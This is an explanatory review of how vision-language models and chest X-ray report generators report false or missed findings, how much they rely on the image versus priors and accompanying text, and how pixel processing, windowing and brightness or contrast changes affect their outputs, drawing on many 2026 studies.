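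All five models that write text often reported abnormalities on normal films, partly because of the prompts. A request for a differential diagnosis encourages a model to list diseases even when the film is normal, and across all films, 96.5% to 98.8% of the five models' answers to this request contained an error. Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT also tended to answer "yes" to the yes-or-no questions, whether or not the finding was there. The rates in the table are therefore much higher than one would expect from a request for an ordinary report.

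Wang and Li suggest that the models report abnormalities that are not there because abnormal reports are over-represented in training data. They didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't fit MIMIC-CXR well, where a third of the frontal images are labeled "no finding" and even abnormal reports contain many normal sentences. General-purpose models were probably trained on a different mixture, including teaching cases and journal articles, which mostly show disease, but their developers haven't published enough about the training data to confirm this.

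Wang and Li also found that the judge gave its highest severity rating to 51.9% of errors on normal films, compared with 27.4% to 43.8% in the other groups. The rating scheme explains some of this difference, because its example of a dangerous error is a pneumothorax falsely reported on a normal film.

The models over-reported common findings and missed rare ones. The most frequent false findings were lung opacity (29.6%), pleural effusion (28.2%) and cardiomegaly (24.1%), which were also the three most common abnormalities in the sample. The models most often missed an enlarged cardiomediastinum (79.8%), fractures (75.0%) and pneumothorax (71.2%). A strong language prior would produce this pattern, because a model that cannot identify what a film shows is most likely to be right if it names a common finding. But only 18 to 30 films showed each of the three rare findings, and "opacity" is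 a loose term that many descriptions of a normal lung could trigger.

Overall, the judge and the keyword program counted 22,560 false findings and 13,542 missed ones. Gemini 3 Flash had nearly six times as many false findings as missed ones. Specialised report generators tend to miss more findings than they falsely report, as the results on IU-Xray showed. BiomedCLIP, which names only findings that match the image well, also missed more than it falsely reported.

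Longer outputs were more likely to contain errors. Outputs with errors averaged 1,297 characters, and those without averaged 402. If we randomly pick one output with an error and one without, the one with the error is longer 78% of the time, or 91% for InternVL2 alone. Flagging outputs longer than 745 characters would catch 68.7% of those with errors and pass 89.3% of those without.

Longer answers may contain more errors for simpler reasons than models relying less on the image as they write. Yes-or-no answers are short and had fewer errors, so length depends partly on the type of question. When a faulty output was compared with a correct one, the faulty output was longer only 65% of the time among free descriptions and 45% among yes-or-no answers, which is slightly worse than guessing. Long answers also name more findings. If each finding independently has a 5% chance of being false, an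 answer with five findings has a 23% chance of containing an error and one with fifteen has a 54% chance, even if the fifteenth is as reliable as the first.

The models' stated confidence was a poor indicator of errors. Qwen2-VL gave a confidence of 100% for 89% of its answers, and 73.6% of those answers contained an error.

### Does the answer depend on the film?

HalluCXR counts false findings, but it can't show whether something in the film misled the model or the model would have given the same answer regardless of the image. Researchers can test this by keeping the question fixed and changing the image.

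*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Five were vision-language models, two were language models that received only the question, and one was a classifier that received only the image. The researchers replaced the X-ray with one from another patient, for whom the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. On 452 X-rays, they blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the abnormality, or a region of equal size elsewhere. They also removed the X-ray, or replaced it with random noise or a photograph of a cat.

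The table gives the share of each system's correct answers that stayed the same. A system that read films perfectly would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second.

| System | Other patient, same correct answer | Other patient, opposite correct answer | Marked region blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (26B) | 77.7% | 46.4% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-VL (32B) | 74.3% | 51.6% | 82.5% |
| MedGemma 1.5 (4B) | 76.1% | 46.5% | 66.5% |
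| Mistral Small 4 (119B) | 86.4% | 85.0% | 60.0% (25 answers) |
| LLaVA-Med (7B) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Image classifier | 82.3% | 40.5% | 93.7% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral Small 4 changed about as many answers when the finding stayed the same as when it changed, so its answers didn't depend on the finding. The other four systems used the image, but after answering correctly for one patient, they gave the same answer about half the time for another patient for whom it was wrong.

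One of the language models given no X-rays scored 55.3% on all the questions, ahead of LLaVA-Med (47.9%) and Mistral Small 4 (46.6%). On the 452 questions about marked abnormalities it scored 91.8%, because the finding was always present and the model usually answered "yes". It did no better than guessing once the researchers gave equal weight to patients with and without the finding. A model can therefore score well on a benchmark because its prior happens to suit the questions.

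With the noise and the cat, by contrast, Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma said "no" whenever they answered a question about whether a finding was present. Gemma 4 mostly refused to answer about the cat because there was no chest. These three models therefore don't report abnormalities in every image, but they do report false ones on chest X-rays. On 100 films without the finding in question, the four systems that use the image wrongly answered "yes" 40% to 49% of the time. Two radiologists who read the same films made fewer such errors. They were right on 86% and 82% of all 200 films, compared with 50% to 73% for the eight systems.

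The results from blacking out part of the image are the hardest to interpret, because a model that keeps its answer may be relying on a prior or on evidence outside the rectangle. The radiologists also kept many of their correct answers when the marked region was hidden, 62% for one and 87% for the other. Two radiologists who checked 120 of the marked regions judged that only 58 and 47 of them, respectively, covered the main location of the finding. Swapping films is also hard to interpret, because two patients differ in more than one finding. If the answer changes, the model used something in the image, but that might be a tube or the type of view.

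The questions in that study had yes-or-no answers. Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026), in *SHOVIR*, applied a similar test to written reports. They covered diseased regions on films from MIMIC-CXR and from PadChest-GR, a Spanish collection, and compared eight models' reports on the covered and original films. They looked for two kinds of shortcut. In a direct shortcut, the model still reports a finding that is covered. In a contextual shortcut, the model stops reporting a finding that is still visible when a disease that often accompanies it is covered.

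In the example with cardiomegaly and oedema, we would expect a contextual shortcut. If the model reports oedema partly because it has reported an enlarged heart, covering the heart should make it less likely to report oedema. But this test can't show whether the link comes from the words the model has already written, because an image encoder can also learn that the two findings occur together. Ruffini and colleagues found that the extent of both shortcuts varied widely between models and between the two collections. The models that wrote the best reports on untouched films weren't always the ones that relied most on the right part of the image.

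Covering a lesion with a black rectangle could change a model's answer simply because ordinary X-rays don't contain such rectangles. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by replacing 219 lesions with plausible tissue in several kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays. They then asked nine current commercial models whether the finding was there. All nine often still reported it, from 41.1% of the erased images for Gemini 4 Argon to 61.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 53.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 58.9%. The models also reported a lesion in 9.0% to 30.9% of unedited images that had none, but never in blank images.

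As a control, the researchers made the same edit elsewhere in each image, leaving the lesion intact. Models denied the lesion, or declined to decide, 27 to 47 percentage points more often after the erasure than after the control edit, so they responded partly to the lesion itself. But something else in the image still led them to report it. In some cases this was probably what remained of the lesion, since a radiologist who didn't know which images were edited saw the finding on 13 of 29 erased images from X-ray, MRI and other radiological scans. Even on the 20 erased images that specialists accepted as free of the finding, the models still reported it 43.3% of the time. The sample is small and only partly made up of chest films. About half of the questions also asked whether the image showed any abnormality, and there may have been one elsewhere in the image.

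Report generators can do worse than these models when the image is blank. *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (2026) compares the reports that several generators wrote from 2,347 MIMIC-CXR cases with those they wrote from blank images. In the published examples, MedVersa and models based on BiomedCLIP, AFLoc, CheXWorld and EGMA described abnormalities when given a blank image. A commercial chatbot can ask for a better image, but a model trained only to write reports has learned to write one for any input, and when the image is blank, the text can come only from patterns learned in training.

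On blank images, report quality (1/RadCliQ) dropped by 0.434 for CheXLoc, the researchers' own model, and by only 0.019 to 0.235 for the others. A small drop may mean that a model makes little use of the film, or that its reports on real films were already poor. A report can also score well without any use of the film. Seibold and colleagues gave every patient in IU-Xray the same normal report and got a GREEN score of 0.615, close to the 0.631 that Zhang and colleagues measured for MedVersa. On MIMIC-CXR, the fixed report scored only 0.160, compared with 0.374 for MedVersa.

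### When the accompanying text is wrong

Text supplied to a model can mislead it, as can text the model has already generated. A report generator may receive the reason for the examination, an earlier report or a colleague's draft. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested what happens when this material is wrong. A radiologist chose 240 films from MIMIC-CXR, confirmed one main finding on each (or that the film was normal) and picked a plausible but incorrect alternative. Ten models first chose the finding from a list of 12 using the film alone, then chose again with extra material that was either truthful or pointed to the alternative.

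The researchers tested InternVL3, Qwen3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Phi-4, MedGemma 1.5, NV-Reason-CXR, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For each model, they used only the films it got right without extra material and measured how often it switched to a wrong answer when the material was added. The table gives averages over the ten models.

| Extra material | Switched to a wrong answer, truthful material | Switched to a wrong answer, misleading material | Share of the misleading switches that went to the suggested finding |
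|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the examination | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note on the current film | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier film | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow drawn on the film | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

Misleading text made the models more likely to report the finding it named, whereas misleading images mostly made their answers less stable without favouring a particular finding. The wrong preliminary note had the strongest effect, but a correct note also had a large one. The models chose the right finding on about 24% of films when they had only the image and on 66% when they also had a note based on the radiologist's actual report, so they were evidently much better at reading the note than the film. A note that names a finding multiplies the odds that the model reports it, as a word the model has just written does,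 but by a larger factor.

The switch rates overstate how much harm the misleading text does. The models abandoned 31% of their correct answers even when the added material was truthful, and a wrong reason for the examination raised that rate by only about 14 percentage points. Some of the abandoned answers were also lucky guesses. Picking at random from 12 options would get 20 of 240 films right on average, and Llama 3.2 got exactly 20 right. Even the best model, NV-Reason-CXR, got only 86 right.

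The models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't say that the note and the film disagreed, as they could in a written report. The misleading text may also have been clearer than the misleading images, since the researchers didn't check whether the earlier films and arrows suggested the wrong finding on their own. The wording of the prompt also matters. In a small pilot, GPT-5.5 switched its answer less often after misleading text when its instructions addressed possible conflicts between the text and the image.

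## What makes an X-ray image dark, and what does the model receive?

A report generator works from pixel values. The X-ray machine, the hospital's archive and the model's own software all change these values between the detector and the image encoder. Two images of the same chest can therefore differ in darkness even if they were taken with the same amount of radiation.

### Exposure is separate from darkness

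On film, radiation blackened the picture directly. Too much gave a dark film and too little gave a pale one, so a bad exposure was easy to spot. A digital detector copes with a much wider range of radiation, and software decides how dark the picture looks. Shepard, Wang and colleagues (2009) describe the steps in *An exposure indicator for digital radiography*. The machine corrects the raw data for faulty pixels, finds the part of the image that shows the anatomy, and applies a curve that turns the measurements into greys. It may also sharpen edges and reduce noise. Hospitals typically archive the processed values.

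Many systems place the anatomy of interest in the middle of the grey range, so a chest image taken with half the intended radiation looks about as dark as one taken with the full amount. If the software locates the anatomy incorrectly, which can happen when the patient has a metal implant, a well-exposed chest image may come out too dark or too light.

Underexposure shows mainly as noise, a grainy variation between neighbouring pixels. Because X-rays arrive as separate photons, a pixel that receives N of them on average will vary by about √N from one exposure to the next. The variation relative to the signal is 1/√N, so halving the exposure raises it by a factor of √2, or about 41%. Overexposure makes a cleaner picture but gives the patient a higher dose, and it visibly degrades the image only when the detector saturates. Every pixel in the saturated area then has the maximum value, so any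 detail there is lost.

Because darkness no longer reveals the exposure, manufacturers provide a number that does. The exposure index (EI) is proportional to the radiation that the detector registered in the relevant part of the image. The deviation index (DI) compares it with a target for that body part and view:

DI = 10 × log₁₀(EI / target EI)

The deviation index (DI) is 0 when the exposure is on target. At half the target it is 10 × log₁₀(0.5), or about −3, and at double the target it is about +3. A DI of +1 means roughly 25% more radiation than intended.

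The DI is useful only if its target exposure is set well. AbuAzzah, Alrehily and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging TG‐116 and TG‐232*, collected the DI of 38,916 digital X-rays of all body parts at one hospital. The average was −3.1, which corresponds to half the target exposure, and only 11.3% of the X-rays were within one unit of zero. Manufacturers or hospitals choose the targets, and many seem to have been chosen poorly, so the low average may not mean that patients were underexposed. Subtracting the average DI for each combination of manufacturer, body region and view raised the share within one unit to 34.3%.

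The operator's choice of preset also affects the DI. Tsalafoutas, AlKhazzam and Kharita (2026), in *Exposure index in digital radiography and its dependence on acquisition parameters*, X-rayed the chest of a dummy on a GE machine and got DIs from 1.9 to 4.1 with different presets. They advise allowing a deviation of at least 2 in either direction before treating it as a warning.

A report generator usually receives none of this information. Medical images are stored in a standard format called DICOM, whose *Exposure Index Macro* keeps the exposure index, its target and the deviation index in fields separate from the pixels. An ordinary conversion to PNG or JPEG drops those fields, so the model can judge the exposure only from the noise in the picture.

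### From 4,096 greys to 256

The original MIMIC-CXR files hold 12-bit values, which allow 4,096 levels of grey. Image encoders usually work with far fewer. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), for example, the encoder was trained with 256 values per colour channel, the most an 8-bit image can hold. If software maps the full 12-bit range evenly to 8 bits, each group of 16 neighbouring levels becomes one.

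People can't see all 4,096 levels either. Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023), in *WindowNet*, put the limit at 700 to 900 shades under the best conditions. Radiologists therefore stretch part of the range over the whole display, and they choose a different part for different regions of the chest. This part is the window. It has a centre, called the level, and a width, and it turns a stored value x into a displayed value between 0 (black) and 1 (white):

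displayed value = (x − lower limit) / width, where lower limit = level − width / 2

Anything below the window's lower limit becomes black, and anything above its upper limit becomes white. If the window covers the full range of 4,096, a pixel with a stored value of 1,600 has a brightness of 0.39 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With a level of 2,500 and a width of 3,000, its brightness is 0.20, and with a level of 1,750 and the same width, it is 0.45. Wollek and colleagues tried all three windows on a classifier, and none was best for every abnormality. Chest X-rays have no single correct window because their pixel values lack a fixed physical scale like that of CT, where air is always −1,000.

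The stored values may also be inverted. Under the current standard, DICOM (2026), the lowest value is black in files labelled MONOCHROME2 and white in files labelled MONOCHROME1. Software that ignores the label will turn a MONOCHROME1 file into a photographic negative, with white lungs and black bones. *MIRROR* (2026), which describes a reporting system, warns that developers can train a model on such images without noticing.

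Developers reduce the files to 8 bits in different ways. Some use the window stored in the file. *A Disease Labeler for Chinese Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2024) does this, taking the first window if the file contains several. *MSK-LLaVA* (2026), which concerns bone X-rays, uses the same rule, and its software returns no image if the file has no window. Others use min-max scaling, which ignores the window and sets the darkest pixel to 0 and the brightest to 255.

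Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) describe the JPEG version of MIMIC-CXR in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*. They applied min-max scaling, corrected inverted images and then equalised the histogram. Histogram equalisation reassigns the greys so that all 256 levels occur about equally often. A pixel's new value depends on the share of pixels in the image that are darker than it, which raises the contrast but also makes the result depend on the borders. If 20% of the pixels in a closely cropped image are darker than a certain spot in the lung, the spot gets a value of about 0.20 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If a black border makes up a quarter of the image, 40% of the pixels are darker than the same spot, and it gets about 0.40.

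The last step before the encoder is normalisation, which subtracts one number from every pixel and divides by another to bring the values into the encoder's input range. Fixed normalisation uses the same two numbers for every image. *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* uses the average and spread of ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, while the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) scales all pixel values to between −1 and 1. Per-image normalisation uses each image's own average and spread, as in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021), a study of classifiers. *MAIRA-2* (2024) combines the two approaches, first scaling each original file by its own minimum and maximum, then applying a fixed average and variance taken from MIMIC-CXR.

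### How the same chest can give different pixels

X-ray machines from different manufacturers produce visibly different images. *Pulmonary abnormality screening on chest x-rays from different machine specifications* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) shows unwindowed X-rays from five hospitals in Vietnam and Indonesia that differ clearly in contrast and noise. In *Debiasing pipeline improves deep learning model generalization* (2022), two public collections were easy to tell apart by brightness and contrast alone until the researchers equalised the histograms. One manufacturer's image style can dominate a training set. Philips machines produced 96.9% of the 1.4 million X-rays used to train *MSK-LLaVA*.

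Min-max scaling can itself create differences in darkness between images. Suppose the darkest pixel in a file is 0 and the brightest part of the patient is 3,000. A lung pixel of 1,200 becomes 0.40. If the radiographer has placed a metal marker beside the patient and it reaches 4,095, the same lung pixel becomes 0.29, so the lung appears darker although its original pixel value is unchanged. Boxes that cover a patient's name can have the same effect, and Sharma and colleagues found black and white boxes in the Mayo Clinic's de-identified images.

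An image's greys can also differ between versions of the same dataset. MAIRA-2 was trained on images prepared from the original files without equalisation, so the JPEG version of a MIMIC-CXR film has different greys from its training images, even though the patient and exposure are identical.

A screenshot saves the greys as displayed, usually at 8 bits, with whatever window the reader had selected. A radiologist examining the spine may raise the window level until the lungs are almost black. If a colleague pastes a screenshot of that view into a chatbot, the model receives nearly black lungs and none of the detail that fell outside the window.

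### A worked example

Suppose healthy lung has a value of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a faint opacity has a value of 0.35. Multiplying every pixel by 0.6 makes the lung 0.15 and the opacity 0.21. Squaring every pixel instead makes them 0.0625 and 0.1225. Either way, the gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06.

Multiplication shrinks every gap in the picture by the same factor, but squaring multiplies the gap between two values by their sum, because b² − a² = (b + a)(b − a). The sum is 0.6 for the lung and the opacity, so their gap shrinks. It is 1.4 for soft tissue at 0.60 and bone at 0.80, so their gap grows from 0.20 to 0.28. Squaring is one case of gamma correction, which raises every pixel to some power. Shin and colleagues use gamma correction to imitate the change in contrast when an X-ray machine runs at a different voltage.

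An example image is divided equally into lung, opacity, soft tissue and bone. Per-image normalisation replaces each value x with (x − m)/s, where m is the image's mean and s its standard deviation. Fixed normalisation uses the same m and s for every image, here the ImageNet red-channel values of 0.485 and 0.229.

| Image | Lung | Opacity | Gap | Gap after per-image normalisation | Gap after fixed normalisation |
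|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Multiplied by 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Squared | 0.0625 | 0.1225 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Per-image normalisation undoes the multiplication by 0.6 because m and s shrink by the same factor as the pixels. It can't undo the squaring, which scales different pixel values by different factors. Fixed normalisation undoes neither, because it subtracts and divides by the same two numbers for every image.

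Histogram equalisation would undo both changes, apart from rounding, because neither changes the order of the pixels from darkest to brightest. No method can restore the differences between pixels that clipping removes. For example, if the lower limit of a window is 0.36, the lung and the opacity both become 0, and rescaling the image cannot bring back the gap between them.

The effect of darkening also depends on when it happens. If a hospital's machine multiplies all the values by 0.6 before MAIRA-2's developers convert the file, the min-max scaling in their conversion reverses the change. If someone darkens the converted PNG in the same way, only the fixed normalisation follows. It doesn't reverse the change, so the model receives smaller differences between pixel values.

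Per-image normalisation can make healthy lung darker because of disease elsewhere. A large pleural effusion turns much of the chest white and raises the average pixel value, so normalisation gives the healthy lung on the other side a lower value than it would have in a healthy patient.

### What darkness could imitate or hide

Radiologists read darkness as a sign of extra air and whiteness as a sign of extra fluid, but a display setting can also produce either. The look-alikes below are expectations based on how these diseases appear on a film, not measurements of how models behave.

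Lungs that look too dark could suggest emphysema, in which the damaged lung has few vessels left, or a pneumothorax. The blood vessels in a normal lung are thin and only slightly paler than their surroundings, so they can disappear in a dark image and leave an area without lung markings. Faint opacities, such as a small nodule or early pneumonia, can disappear in the same way. An image that is too dark could therefore lead to both a false finding and a missed one in the same report.

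Lungs that look too light could suggest oedema, or consolidation if one region looks paler than the rest. This is more likely on a bedside film, where the lungs are often already whiter.

Shape should help to distinguish disease from a change in brightness. Changing the brightness doesn't flatten the diaphragm, as emphysema tends to, and it doesn't add the fine line of a pneumothorax or blur the vessels. It can, however, make the line or the vessels too faint to see. Unlike a radiologist, a report generator that receives a single converted image can't adjust the display window and look again.

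Changing the window doesn't help with true underexposure. Shepard and colleagues warn that noise may obscure subtle details, and stretching the greys amplifies the noise too. Noise may also be related to how sick the patient is. Shin and colleagues note that mobile bedside machines usually produce noisier images because their generators are less powerful. A model trained on such films could learn to associate graininess with the diseases of very sick patients, and then report those diseases more readily when a healthier patient's film is grainy.

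## Do the reported findings change when the image is made darker or lighter?

Borderline findings probably do change, but there seems to be no published experiment that measures how often when only brightness, contrast or gamma is altered. A researcher could test this by having a report generator describe an X-ray, darkening the same file, having the generator describe it again, and counting the findings that appear or disappear. If the generator always picks the most likely word, any difference between the two reports comes from the darkening.

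The closest studies do not directly test whether making an image darker or lighter changes the reported findings. One scores full reports on good and poor films, but the films show different patients. Others change the brightness or contrast of the same image, but they test systems that answer multiple-choice questions, classify images or rate image quality rather than write reports.

### Full reports on poor films

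Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Radiology Report Generation for Low-Quality X-Ray Images*, divided frontal films from MIMIC-CXR into three groups. The standard group comes from stationary X-ray machines. A vision-language model from the Qwen family selected the films for the other two, which the researchers call mildly and severely suboptimal. For each film, the model received the image, European quality criteria for X-rays, four automatic image-quality scores and the deviation index, which compares the exposure with its target.

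The grade reflects much more than darkness. A film can get a low grade because the patient moved, lay at an angle or was too breathless to cooperate. The deviation index doesn't measure darkness.

Zhu and colleagues checked the grader on retakes, the films a radiographer takes straight away when the first one fails because of motion, underexposure or bad positioning. They searched MIMIC-CXR for consecutive films in the same view, taken within 30 minutes of each other and covering nearly the same area, and had radiologists confirm the pairs, which left 100. They counted the grader as correct if it rated the first film no higher than the second, and it was correct on 99% of pairs. This is weak evidence that the grader works, because one that gave every film the same grade would be correct on all of them.

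The pairs would suit a test of report generators well, since both films show the same chest at almost the same moment. The researchers illustrate one pair, in which the report on the retake was closer to the radiologist's report, but they give no report scores for the whole set. Their main test compares films of different patients. The table shows the results for R2GenGPT, a report generator from 2023. (BLEU-4 works like BLEU-2 but counts sequences of up to four words.)

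| R2GenGPT | Standard (1,780 films) | Mildly suboptimal (515) | Severely suboptimal (514) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.123 | 0.092 | 0.095 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.279 | 0.255 | 0.269 |
| CheXbert precision | 0.337 | 0.353 | 0.320 |
| CheXbert recall | 0.254 | 0.288 | 0.274 |
| CheXbert F1 | 0.275 | 0.291 | 0.275 |

Zhu and colleagues describe consistent declines from one group to the next, but of the nine measures they report, only METEOR, another word-overlap score, fell at both steps. BLEU-4 and RadGraph F1 were lowest on the mildly suboptimal films, and CheXbert F1 was highest there. For a version of Qwen3-VL that the researchers had trained on X-ray reports, CheXbert F1 rose as the films got worse (0.252, 0.269 and 0.274), while RadGraph F1 fell (0.271, 0.257 and 0.250).

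The models' F1 could stay steady even if they read poor films less well than good ones, because worse films come from sicker patients and F1 rises when a disease is more common. Only 14.0% of the mildly suboptimal films and 11.1% of the severely suboptimal ones have the label "no finding", compared with a third of all frontal images in MIMIC-CXR. To see how disease frequency affects F1, consider a model with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 90%. Its F1 is 0.42 if 10 of 100 patients have the disease (five found, five missed, nine false alarms) and 0.58 if 30 have it (15 found, 15 missed, seven false alarms).

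The drop in BLEU-4 is just as hard to interpret. Reports on very sick patients contain fewer stock sentences about normal anatomy, so a model is less likely to match them word for word, even when the film is good. Report scores differ between these groups of films, but it is unclear from the study how much of the difference is due to the films themselves.

### Training a model to ignore film quality

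Zhu and colleagues also tried to make R2GenGPT depend less on film quality. At each training step, the program splits the three groups at random into two sets, S and Q. It works out the parameter change that would lower the error on S and applies it to a temporary copy of the model. It then adjusts the real model so that the copy makes smaller errors on Q. For a small step size α, this is roughly the same as minimising

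error on Q − α × (g_Q · g_S)

Here g_S and g_Q are the gradients, which measure how the error on each set changes with each parameter. Their product is positive when the same change reduces the error on both sets, and negative when a change that reduces the error on one set increases it on the other. Training therefore favours changes that reduce the error on both good and poor films.

The method assumes that signs of disease look similar in films of any quality, while noise and other defects do not. But phrases such as "no pneumothorax" occur in all three groups, so the method may strengthen the language prior too.

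The method helped more on mildly suboptimal films than on severely suboptimal ones. On the mildly suboptimal films, CheXbert F1 rose from 0.291 to 0.321. Precision rose from 0.353 to 0.411 according to the results table, although the paper's text gives 0.461. On the severely suboptimal films, F1 rose only from 0.275 to 0.277, the same gain as on standard films. On another 669 poor films from MIMIC-CXR's official test set, F1 rose from 0.286 to 0.307. The experiment wasn't designed to test darkness separately.

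### Changing the greys and nothing else

To isolate the effect of brightness, researchers have to change an image's brightness and nothing else. *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test 40 vision-language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, MedGemma and Lingshu. The models answered 24,894 multiple-choice questions about seven kinds of medical image, from X-rays to photographs of skin. The study distorted the images in 18 ways, each at two strengths set by three radiologists. The mild level left the diagnostic features intact, and the severe level made diagnosis difficult but still possible.

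Three of the 18 distortions change only the greys or colours: a uniform shift in brightness, a gamma correction and a reduction in contrast. The table gives the average loss of accuracy over all 40 models and both strengths.

| Distortion | Loss of accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Brightness, gamma and contrast | 2.0 |
| Blur and low resolution | 3.0 |
| Noise | 3.2 |
| Movement, mostly rotation of the image | 4.6 |
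| Artefacts of particular techniques | 5.4 |

The artefacts in the last row occur only in CT, MRI and tissue slides, not X-rays. Among the other rows, changes in brightness and contrast did the least harm. The loss varied between models. For example, it was 0.4 points for the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma and 4.0 for GPT-5.

The 2-point loss is an average of mild and severe changes, so the loss from severe changes alone could be larger. Across all distortions together, most models lost little accuracy at the mild level and much more at the severe one. Lingshu's accuracy, for example, fell from 69.7% on clean images to 67.5% at the mild level and 61.3% at the severe level. If mild changes in brightness did no harm, severe ones would have lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

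The change in accuracy also understates how many answers change when some become wrong and others become right. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, darkening makes eight right answers wrong and six wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by 2 points, but 14 answers have changed, and a doctor comparing the two reports for each patient would notice all of them.

Repeating the question wouldn't reliably reveal wrong answers. Liu and colleagues put each question to a model ten times and measured its confidence by how well the answers agreed, from 0 for an even spread over all the options to 1 for ten identical answers. Every model's confidence exceeded its accuracy, and the gap grew as the images got worse, so the models went on giving consistent answers while more of those answers were wrong. These results combine all the distortions, so we can't tell whether brightness changes alone have the same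 effect.

*Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts* (Cheng, Ong and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2025) presents an earlier benchmark. According to Liu and colleagues, the benchmark has 6,600 questions covering three kinds of image and five kinds of degradation, and it tests only whether a model detects disease.

### Contrast does more damage than brightness

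*MedQ-Deg* groups brightness with contrast and doesn't give separate figures for X-rays under these changes. Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025) separate brightness from contrast in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*. They tested five models that match an image to the closest of a few written labels, so none of them writes a report. One is their own model, RobustMedCLIP, which they adapted using a small number of clean images of several kinds. They used two benchmarks, their own MediMeta-C and the older MedMNIST-C, with several strengths of each distortion.

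The table shows the share of chest X-rays in MedMNIST-C that each model classified correctly as normal or pneumonia.

| Model | Unchanged | Brightness changed | Contrast changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.1% | 59.6% |
| MedCLIP | 80.1% | 78.7% | 54.3% |
| BioMedCLIP | 52.6% | 53.9% | 42.6% |
| UniMedCLIP | 37.7% | 37.8% | 50.8% |
| RobustMedCLIP | 87.0% | 88.1% | 73.5% |

Adjusting the brightness changed every model's accuracy by less than two points, but adjusting the contrast lowered MedCLIP's accuracy by 26 points and RobustMedCLIP's by 14. This fits how the two adjustments affect pixels. Shifting every pixel by the same amount preserves the differences between them until some reach pure black or white, whereas lowering the contrast shrinks all the differences.

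We can learn little from the other three models, because even on unchanged images they all scored below the 62.5% that always answering "pneumonia" would have achieved on these films. On MediMeta-C, where the models had to distinguish normal films from bacterial and viral pneumonia, BioMedCLIP scored exactly 37.50% both on unchanged films and after brightness changes. It probably gave the same answer for every film, which would make its score stable but the model useless for diagnosis.

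RobustMedCLIP had some ability on MediMeta-C, where brightness mattered more. Brightness changes lowered its accuracy from 60.9% to 53.3%, and contrast changes lowered it to 47.4%. A brightness change can therefore be harmless in one test and lower accuracy by nearly eight points in another, depending on the images and how fine a distinction the model has to make.

### Can a model tell that a film is too dark?

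A report generator would be safer if it could warn the reader about a badly displayed X-ray. In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026) asked 16 openly available vision-language models to rate the quality of images from MediMeta-C on a scale from 1 to 5. Brightness changes lowered the average rating by only 0.81%, compared with 20.58% for pixelation, which replaces fine detail with coarse blocks.

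Changing the brightness also had little effect on the models' internal representations of the images. The average distance between the representations of clean and altered images was 6.19 for brightness, compared with 49.29 for pixelation. The brightness changes may have done little harm, in which case a high rating was correct. Or the models may be insensitive to brightness and would rate a film highly even if it were too dark to read. We can't tell which is true from the ratings, because the researchers didn't ask the models to find disease in the images.

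The ratings changed much more with the wording of the prompt than with the brightness of the image. When the prompt said that the image came from an old device, the average rating of the same clean image fell by 14.7%, about 18 times as much as when the brightness changed. When the prompt said that it came from a world-class institution, the rating rose by 17.15%. A model's claim that a film is of good quality is therefore poor evidence that its brightness is acceptable.

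### Image encoders and classifiers

A change in brightness that confuses a report generator's image encoder may also affect the report. In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) tested four encoders. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a small network on top of it to predict 14 diseases from 78,468 chest X-rays. They then altered 1,000 test films. To change brightness, they multiplied every pixel by 0.3, 0.6, 1.6 or 2.2. To change contrast, they multiplied each pixel's distance from the image's average by 0.2, 0.4, 1.8 or 2.5.

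They measured performance with the AUC, the probability that the system gives a higher score to a patient with a disease than to one without it. A system that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. The table shows the results for the highest factor of each kind, so its brightness column covers only lightened films.

| Encoder | Unchanged | Brightness × 2.2 | Contrast × 2.5 | Strong noise |
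|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXWorld | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| X-WIN | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| RadJEPA | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| I-JEPA | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

The three encoders trained on medical images lost more performance from changes in brightness and contrast than from noise. I-JEPA, which was trained on ordinary photographs, lost more from noise. RadJEPA, which its developers have also tested inside report-writing models, did little better than guessing on strongly lightened films.

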